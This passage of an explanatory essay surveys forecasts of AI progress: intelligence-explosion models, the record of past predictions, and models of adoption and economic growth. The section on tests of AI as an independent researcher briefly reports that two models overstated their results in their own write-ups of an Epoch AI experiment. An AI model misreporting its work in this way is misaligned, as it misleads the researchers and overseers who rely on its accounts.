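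Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that many past innovations helped mainly at large scale, which weakens that reply. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either A or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once A exceeds training compute, better algorithms add nothing until the company trains a larger model. But researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't depend on its growth.

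In practice, compute won't stay fixed, because more capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. The full model of Cunningham and colleagues includes this feedback loop. The loop could sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone could not, but the acceleration would be slower, and the size of the economy would eventually limit how much companies can spend.

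### Human judgement

AI might also do most research tasks well but remain poor at a few that matter, such as choosing which question to study. The pace of research would then be limited by how fast people do those tasks. Extra AI labour would become less and less valuable, a point for which Cunningham and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist who studies AI's role in research and development.

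Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this idea into a model. He objects to models like Forethought's because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a growing share of them. He calls that share "capability", and he calls the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks "efficiency".

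A software-only explosion requires AI's capability and efficiency to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do, while improving capability alone means the same compute has to cover more tasks, leaving too little for each.

Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks and has unlimited compute. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 10 per cent, and total output rises at most tenfold. If more of one task can partly make up for less of another, to the degree Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. So whether human judgement is a serious bottleneck depends heavily on how easily other work can replace it, which nobody has measured well.

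Tadepalli expressed each requirement as a return that must exceed 1. His baseline estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). For the capability estimate, he combined the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's tasks, and calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.

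Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

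The estimate for capability is probably the more optimistic of the two. It assumes that an AI model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. OpenAI's data on its own agents suggest that the kind of work matters a lot too, and choosing a good research question may remain hard however long AI can work on it. The estimate also leaves out compute for experiments. On the other hand, it leaves out the possibility that AI will fully automate research or judge research directions better than any person, except as a gain in efficiency.

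Tadepalli's result is more favourable to an explosion than that of Cunningham and colleagues, partly because he asked whether progress would eventually sustain itself if past trends in automation and efficiency continued, while they estimated how much an extra point of capability has recently helped research. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later.

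### Data

Some researchers think that better data account for most of what is usually counted as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge that makes this argument. Developers can probably benefit only once from filtering bad text out of the training data. But they can keep buying or making specialised data, such as practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI may help to produce these tasks.

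A shortage of data would probably affect some skills much more than others. Programming and mathematics, which have easily checked answers, would probably be affected least, and AI research needs these skills most. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow abilities than in all abilities. METR's study is similarly narrow, since it measured progress on well-specified tasks. Such measurements could overstate or understate progress, though. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks had not begun to rise much faster, even while AI was solving famous open problems.

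### Tests of AI as an independent researcher

AI working alone has performed less well in experiments than METR's study might suggest. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent such a method.

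In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in then-unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Three research problems are too few to estimate how often AI would succeed, but they suggest that carrying out research is easier for AI than deciding what is worth trying and judging whether it worked. Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is also improving. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

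These failures are consistent with METR's finding, because most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI helping people rather than replacing them. One employee told METR that the company had discovered very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. People still supplied the ideas and judged the results, the parts that the agents in both experiments did badly. This division of work may already be changing. According to Rodriguez, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish in early 2026 but about a quarter of it by August, still under human supervision.

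## How have earlier forecasts of machine intelligence turned out?

Forecasts of future inventions, as opposed to the cost of an existing product, have a mediocre record. The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which he counted as accurate.

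Three of the four best-rated forecasts concerned computing or communications: cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in underlying technologies, because falling costs let more people experiment, which keeps the trend going. The economist John Kay adds that projections made in 1966 from past progress in materials, transport and drugs would have been far too optimistic. Electronics was the only large field where such projections would have been too low. This is encouraging for AI, which runs on electronics, but a forecaster in 1967 could not have known that progress in transport would slow while progress in chips continued.

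Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) points out that they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to medium or hard general-knowledge questions are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. But the 45 per cent figure is rough because the judges disagreed about vague items such as new techniques for keeping fit. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the innovations seemed, so we can't tell how surprising the successes were.

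One-year AI forecasts have done about as well. The annual State of AI Report graded its own 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Forecasters choose how bold to be, so these similar results don't mean that one year ahead is as hard to predict as thirty-three years ahead.

Predictions of human-level AI have a worse reputation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that AI models largely drafted and researchers checked. It cites a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to say human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing.

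A typical forecast of machine intelligence combines a trend in an input such as computing power, a claim about the abilities it will bring, and a date for a milestone. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

### Hardware trends

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation a machine would need to match the human retina and scaled the figure up to the whole brain, which gave about 10^13 calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match human intelligence by 2010. Computing power kept growing, and supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

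In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to about 10^14 calculations per second and predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s. He was right about the hardware. A video-game graphics card released in 2025 for about $2,000 performs roughly that many. But the most capable AI models of 2026 need large data centres for training, and a comparison with a working adult brain does not account for the computation used in training.

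Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns extends the same trend, predicted in 2005 that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 10 per cent chance that an AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming by 2018, a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and a 90 per cent chance by 2050. Both assumed that computing power would keep growing exponentially and that researchers would find ways to use it.

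Neither date had arrived by late 2026, but both looked much more plausible than they had ten years earlier. AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, although people still supervised its research. Whether Legg's milestone arrives by 2028 may depend on whether "science" includes choosing which questions to study.

The method deserves only limited credit, because we remember these three forecasters partly for dates that now look reasonable. Others who were just as confident were badly wrong. For example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sarma and colleagues conclude that algorithms, data and training methods matter in addition to having enough hardware.

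### Comparisons with the brain and evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the most influential forecast based on biology. She tried to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation training such a system would require, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how much computation someone would be willing to buy each year. Her forecast date is when the amount bought exceeds the amount needed.

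The amount of training computation needed is hard to estimate, so Cotra used several biological "anchors". One is the computation a brain does as a person grows up. If a brain does 10^15 calculations per second, a common rough estimate, it does about 10^24 in thirty years. Another is all the computation that nervous systems did over the course of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10^41. Even if training computation grew fivefold every year, it would take 24 years to go from the lower figure to the higher, so the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor. Cotra's weighting gave a median date of about 2050.

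In a 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that brains and computer programs use computation too differently for us to estimate a program's needs from a brain's. A better algorithm can greatly reduce the computation a program needs, and we can't tell from biology when someone will find one. He also pointed out that Moravec had used the same kind of argument in his forecast for 2010, which failed.

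Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are better for setting bounds than for naming a year. Evolution produced intelligence, so repeating its search should be enough to produce it again. But this reasoning has a gap, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in 2012. Intelligent observers always find themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it succeeds on only one planet in 10^1,000. If success is that rare, a single rerun would almost certainly fail. They concluded that the argument still holds, partly because octopuses, crows and elephants evolved some of the relevant traits separately.

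Cotra underestimated how quickly computation would grow and algorithms would improve, and in 2022 she moved her median forecast to about 2040. Training runs also passed 10^24 calculations that year without producing transformative AI, so the simplest version of the lifetime comparison underestimated the computation required. Yudkowsky was right that the anchors could not determine when transformative AI would arrive, but his objection does not provide a better forecast. The growth in computation that Cotra tracked also turned out to matter a great deal.

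### Epoch AI's forecast from computing power

In its 2023 essay on compute, Epoch AI estimated a 47 per cent probability that transformative AI would arrive before 2043. Its main assumptions were that computing power would remain the most important driver of progress, that a shortage of data would not stop that progress, and that average performance over many tasks would be fairly predictable from scale. It gave a less than 20 per cent chance that a single AI system would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

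The essay also explains why such an AI would transform the economy. At its assumed price of computing, 10^15 calculations per second cost about $9 an hour. If software could do as much useful work as a human brain with the same amount of computation, companies could add AI workers at that price as fast as factories could make chips. An economy that reinvested about 45 per cent of its output in computing hardware would grow by more than 30 per cent a year, even without new inventions.

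By late 2026, the input trend had held and a shortage of data had not stopped progress. The claim about ability was less accurate, because a 2023 formula relating performance to training compute would not have predicted the faster progress of later reasoning models.

It is too early to score the forecast's date. If the 47 per cent were spread evenly across the years, the chance of transformative AI arriving would be about 3 per cent a year, and the chance of three and a half years passing without it would be about 90 per cent. Its absence so far is therefore almost no evidence against the forecast.

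Other models based on compute give quite different dates. In March 2026, an Epoch AI model that uses scaling laws instead of biology to set an upper limit on the compute required had a median date of about 2033. Sarma and colleagues point out that hardly anyone has independently reproduced or stress-tested such models.

### Expert surveys

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked AI researchers when there will be a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task.

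| Year of survey | Median answer | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The median forecast hardly changed over six years, then fell by 13 years in a single year. This was a reasonable reaction, since the researchers had just seen ChatGPT and its successors, but it also shows that their earlier answers had little value as predictions. The 2023 median is back within the range of 15 to 25 years ahead that forecasters have long favoured.

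The wording of a question affects forecasts even more than the news does. The same survey also asked when machines would be able to do every human job, and the median answer was 2116, which is 69 years later than the median for all tasks. The two achievements ought to be nearly the same, so many respondents evidently had no settled estimate and were reacting to the phrasing.

Experts also disagree widely about specific achievements. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 per cent. In September 2026, less than a year after the survey results appeared, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow ("Why would you ruin your career?", Live Science,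 September 2026). The outcome favours the more confident group, which had given it about 2.7 times the probability that the other group did, and the early date probably strengthens the case.

Public forecasting platforms react faster than surveys. On Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus users have a good record on short, clearly worded questions, but a question about AGI needs a test that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues note that the site's test is easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, which makes the forecast date earlier.

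### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story instead of a probability distribution. In it, a fictional American company automates programming in early 2027, uses this to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had some credibility as a forecaster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2021 story about the years to 2026 reads like a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history.

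The dates in *AI 2027* are easy to misread as median forecasts. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that the timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, 2027 was only the most likely single year, and the medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and each later year a little less, can have a median several years after 2027.

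In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the many testable figures in its story *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
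| Leading company worth $500 billion by June | October |

Scores on the software benchmark rose only about a fifth as much as predicted, while revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Respondents to a public survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, made similar mistakes. They expected a score of 88 per cent on the same benchmark by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

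The 65 per cent figure depends on the graders' choices. They averaged over categories such as compute and revenue, whereas averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave 75 per cent, mainly because seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. The time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of the central path in their forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

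In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. It also listed some predictions that had clearly failed. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, though it did so in the scenario, and leading American companies were less secure than the scenario described. Public concern about AI had not risen at all in the poll the group had chosen to track.

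The group's own dates moved later and then earlier over this period. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

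The largest revision came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4 per cent chance, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

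Other measures were well behind the forecast. At the scenario's pace, the group's 2025 model implied that AI would complete three-week programming tasks (120 working hours) with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. In November, the best public models reached 27 hours at only 50 per cent success. Naam criticises such forecasts using data from OpenAI and Google, which suggest an even larger shortfall on real work.

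The scenario predicted the direction of events and the growing use of AI in research well, but it was unreliable on how far particular abilities would advance. Its central claim, about superintelligence in 2027, was still unresolved in December 2026. Even thezvi, who expects very fast progress, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent.

### What can be scored

Forecasters don't agree on what counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while some definitions require a system to pursue its own goals and others require it to automate AI research. One group of researchers scores AI on ten human mental abilities, and gave GPT-4 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. Even these scores don't settle how close AGI is. The remaining abilities might be much harder than the others, so a system that beats people in 80 per cent of fields could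 be close to AGI or decades away from it.

Loose definitions also let forecasters claim success too easily. Someone who predicted "human-level AI by 2026" could cite AI's results in mathematics, while a critic could cite the research questions that AI agents failed to answer well. Specific forecasts avoid this problem but often concern something less important. A predicted benchmark score is easy to check, but AI 2027's error on SWE-bench is weak evidence about when AI will automate research.

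Sarma and colleagues rate the common signals by how consistent and independent they are. They rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust, the continuation of scaling laws as moderately robust, and specific dates as weak. In the forecasts above, too, the input trend was usually the most accurate part. But compute is only one requirement for AI, and heavy investment may reflect companies' fear of falling behind as much as knowledge of what is coming.

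The review also gives a high rating to the general shift towards earlier dates, because surveys, prediction platforms and compute models all moved the same way. That rating seems too high, because the forecasters read the same news and often one another's work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements, as the review partly acknowledges.

The shift shows that earlier forecasts reacted too slowly. If forecasters had used all the available evidence, they would have been about as likely to move their dates later as earlier. One big surprise, such as the success of language models, could explain a single move, but the revisions continued for years. Even people close to the research underestimated its pace in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according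 to thezvi, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

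## Can these models predict what AI will do to society?

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story about the years to 2026 that was remarkably accurate about AI systems. But according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), his predictions of social effects mostly got even the direction wrong, as he later accepted. Other forecasters had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections on a large scale, which did not happen, while the spread of AI companions surprised most observers.

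Radiology is a similar case. About ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Narayanan (2026) points out in *What will be left for us to work on?* that radiologists adopted AI enthusiastically and their number has grown, partly because people want more of a service when it gets faster and cheaper. A trend in capability can't predict such results, because they depend on how many people use a technology, what they use it for and what they reorganise around it. Each of these needs its own model.

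### How adoption spreads

The standard model of diffusion comes from Frank Bass, an American marketing researcher, who published it in 1969. He assumed that people adopt a product for two reasons: they hear about it from advertising or the news, or they copy people who already have it. If m people will eventually adopt and N have done so, then

new users this year = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

Here p is the strength of outside influence and q is the strength of imitation. The table shows how two products spread, each to 100 eventual users. Product A has a p of 0.03 and a q of 0.38, which are typical of consumer goods. Product B has a p of 0.2 and a q of 0.1, because it gets a lot of publicity but spreads little by imitation.

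| Year | A: new users | A: all users | B: new users | B: all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 18 | 38 |
| 4 | 7 | 19 | 12 | 64 |
| 8 | 11 | 59 | 4 | 90 |
| 12 | 5 | 91 | 1 | 98 |

Product A follows an S-curve, while product B grows fastest in its first year and then slows. A forecaster who saw only the first year would learn a lot about p but almost nothing about q.

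A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor object that social networks are of little use until one's friends join, that Spotify was invitation-only at first, and that people trying ChatGPT out of curiosity for two months is weak evidence of lasting use. They add that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. But growth then picked up again, and a burst of curiosity can't explain the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI announced in October 2025.

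The eventual number of users, m, is also hard to estimate early. In 2005 Theodore Modis, the physicist who criticised Kurzweil's curves, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people. Fisher and Severini report that about 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet and that the share is still rising. Modis presented his figure as a rough illustration, but such errors are typical when a ceiling is estimated from the early part of a curve.

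### Many users, few hours

Measured by the share of people who use it, AI has spread faster than earlier computing technologies. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, that about 55 per cent of working-age American adults used generative AI. Three years after the first mass-market product, the figures were about 20 per cent for the personal computer and 30 per cent for the internet. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's lead, because a computer cost thousands of dollars, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

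Measures of how much people use AI are far less impressive. Narayanan's slides for a 2025 World Bank conference cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. *AI: A Normal Technology?*, an essay in a finance newsletter, describes a similar pattern in a survey of 6,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Sixty-nine per cent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent.

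A high adoption figure also may not show how people use the technology. Most American doctors report using AI, but that includes typing up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Reasoning models had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year before GPT-5, but fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on a given day. When GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically, use of reasoning rose sharply, which suggests that the product's design had partly limited its use.

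Several of these figures predate the most capable AI agents, so the share of working hours has probably risen since. They still show why forecasters need to specify how they measure adoption, since most people can be using AI in the same year that it does 3 per cent of the work.

### Why electricity took forty years

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries adopt it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. Such technologies tend to raise output only after a delay. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David traced this delay for electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the decade that followed.

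Before electrification, a factory ran on one large steam engine, which turned all its machines through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, but gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. The change also required new ways of training and managing workers. Narayanan says the whole process took 40 years and expects AI to need a similar reorganisation.

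David attributed part of the delay to old factories that still worked, which owners had no reason to scrap. This should delay AI less, because a company can start using a new model without scrapping anything. Retraining workers, writing new contracts and changing laws will still take time.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) showed that the statistics exaggerate the delay. A company that adopts a general-purpose technology has to spend time redesigning its work, and the new procedures and skills are a form of capital that official figures mostly leave out. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the company moves five of them to redesigning its procedures. Measured output falls to 95, although the company has also produced five workers' worth of know-how. When output later rises to 110 with the same 100 workers, the statistics count the whole gain as productivity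 growth and none of it as a return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, a path the economists call the productivity J-curve. They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent above its official level if the statistics had counted such investment related to computers and software.

The early evidence on AI fits the bottom of a J-curve. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found minimal effects on the Danish labour market up to early 2024. They also cite a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. But a technology with no important effect would produce the same flat statistics in its early years. To tell the two apart, economists would have to measure how much companies spend on reorganisation,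 which few of them record.

Even if AI is widely adopted, it may raise productivity growth only temporarily. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour while it spread, and growth then returned to its old rate. Similarly, if AI saved every worker 5 per cent of their time and took ten years to spread, it would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth for that decade and nothing afterwards. The dynamo kept leading to new inventions, and the microscope made research more productive, so their effects on growth lasted longer. Forecasts of AI's economic effects therefore depend heavily on how much it speeds up research outside AI companies.

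### Perez's technological revolutions

The economist Carlota Perez has a theory of how technological revolutions unfold, including their financial bubbles. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she identified five revolutions and dated each from one event: Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, the Rocket steam locomotive in 1829, Carnegie's steelworks in 1875, the Model T Ford in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Each begins with an installation period, when investors put large sums into the new industry and inequality grows. A crash usually follows. If governments then reform their institutions to suit the technology, its benefits spread through the economy during a deployment period.

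Perez's theory is a useful reminder that a crash in AI shares would not show that the technology had failed, since the railways survived the collapse of railway shares in the 1840s. It is much weaker as a forecasting tool. The gaps between her starting dates for technological revolutions are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. Added to 1971, the most recent date, they allow the next revolution to start anywhere from 2004 to 2034. The smartphone would therefore fit as well as ChatGPT, even though the average gap of 50 years gives 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Perez herself argued in 2024 that AI belongs to the revolution that began in 1971.

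If AI is a sixth revolution, Perez's theory predicts a speculative boom, a crash and only then broad prosperity. If AI belongs to the fifth, the installation period ended long ago, and today's investment boom is harder to explain. Because the theory is based on five cases, with dates that Perez picked after the fact, it could be made to fit either outcome. A proper test would need rules, fixed in advance, for deciding when a revolution starts and when it moves into deployment.

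### GATE, a model of automation and growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects it to add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. In March 2025 Epoch AI published *GATE*, a model meant to bring the two sides together. It has three linked parts. Investment buys computing power and research, which increase effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" it can supply. Those workers raise output, some of which pays for more AI. The model assumes that a single planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time.

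The link from compute to automation is an assumption, and it largely determines the timing. Automation begins to rise when effective compute reaches T/10^Δ and is complete at T, but nobody has measured either T or Δ. Between those two points, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same share of tasks. If AI starts with 10 per cent of tasks and Δ is 4, each tenfold increase automates another 22.5 per cent. Effective training compute has recently grown about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, automation would rise from 10 per cent to 100 per cent of tasks in 3.6 years, or in 7.2 years if Δ were 8.

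As in Tadepalli's model of automated research, much also depends on how far one task can make up for another. GATE combines tasks with the formula

labour input = (average of Xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Xᵢ is the amount of task i that people and AI do together. A ρ below zero means that tasks hold one another back, and the default is −0.65. The table gives the most that the labour input could grow, according to this formula, if AI did its share of tasks in unlimited quantity.

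| Share of tasks AI can do | Default, workers move to other tasks | Default, workers can't move | Fixed proportions, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 2.9-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 345-fold | 35-fold | 10-fold |

Output would grow less than this at first, because production also requires buildings, machines and land. Still, the first column shows why GATE produces rapid growth long before AI can do everything. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth on the default settings exceeds 20 per cent a year when AI can do about 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

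Potlogea and Ho then made more pessimistic assumptions: that AI developers captured less of the benefit of their research, that investors doubted AI could ever do more than 30 per cent of tasks, and that workers could not change jobs. In the model, world output still grew by 12 per cent a year once AI did 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

Some of the model's numbers are plainly wrong. The default run shows the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Actual spending is rising fast but is far lower. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks had doubled as a share of American output, to 1.4 per cent, by early 2026.

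Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward even slightly could justify enormous spending. But this reasoning assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task. Investors who doubt that, or who expect governments to tax or restrict the profits, have good reason to spend less. It seems to me that the gap reflects errors in the model at least as much as mistakes by investors, and Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

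GATE also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster, and lets software replace people in physical work without robots, which makes its predicted growth too fast. In its announcement of GATE (2025), Epoch AI therefore advises readers to treat the results as a description of how the parts interact, not as precise predictions. The model's planner also hands a task to AI as soon as that is worthwhile, so the model omits delays like the decades that factory owners spent learning to use electricity.

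### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that delay in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, but over decades. They divide the process into four stages: better methods, useful products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and adaptation is the slowest. Narayanan thinks adaptation has not really begun even in software engineering, where AI agents spread early.

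One speed limit is the need to learn from the real world. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, contrasts the chess program AlphaZero, which surpassed every human after about three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about twenty years of development and field trials. Another limit is the work surrounding the task that AI speeds up. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering. The rest includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made that third ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a project would still take 70 per cent as long as before.

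Those who expect rapid diffusion reply that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a dynamo, could redesign a factory. In Sarma and colleagues' account of the argument, such a system might adapt to each organisation and learn on the job, while companies that waited would lose out to competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits come from outside the technology. For example, better software does not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow thousands of patients for years.

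Neither side fully answers the other's objection. Potlogea and Ho added obstacles to GATE and still found rapid growth, but they did not include slow institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue from technologies that could not help with their own adoption, and they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They also call their central claim almost a tautology and decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, which makes the claim hard to test. Still, world growth of 10 per cent a year in the early 2030s would be strong evidence against them, and growth of 3 per cent despite AI that could do most office work would be strong evidence against GATE.

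Tests of reliability offer some support to both sides. Narayanan's team at Princeton examined models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same task right every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy is useful if it always handles the same 70 per cent of tasks, but much less useful if it might fail at any task. Rising test scores therefore overstated how useful agents had become, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But better technology could make agents more reliable without any change in institutions.

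Even reliable AI would leave some steps slow. Suppose AI raises a laboratory's output from ten hypotheses a month to fifteen, and the number it tests from eight to nine. The backlog of untested hypotheses then grows three times as fast, but the laboratory also tests 12.5 per cent more hypotheses. In GATE's formula, too, the slowest tasks limit the gain. The two sides disagree about how long such steps will stay slow.

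### Beliefs about history

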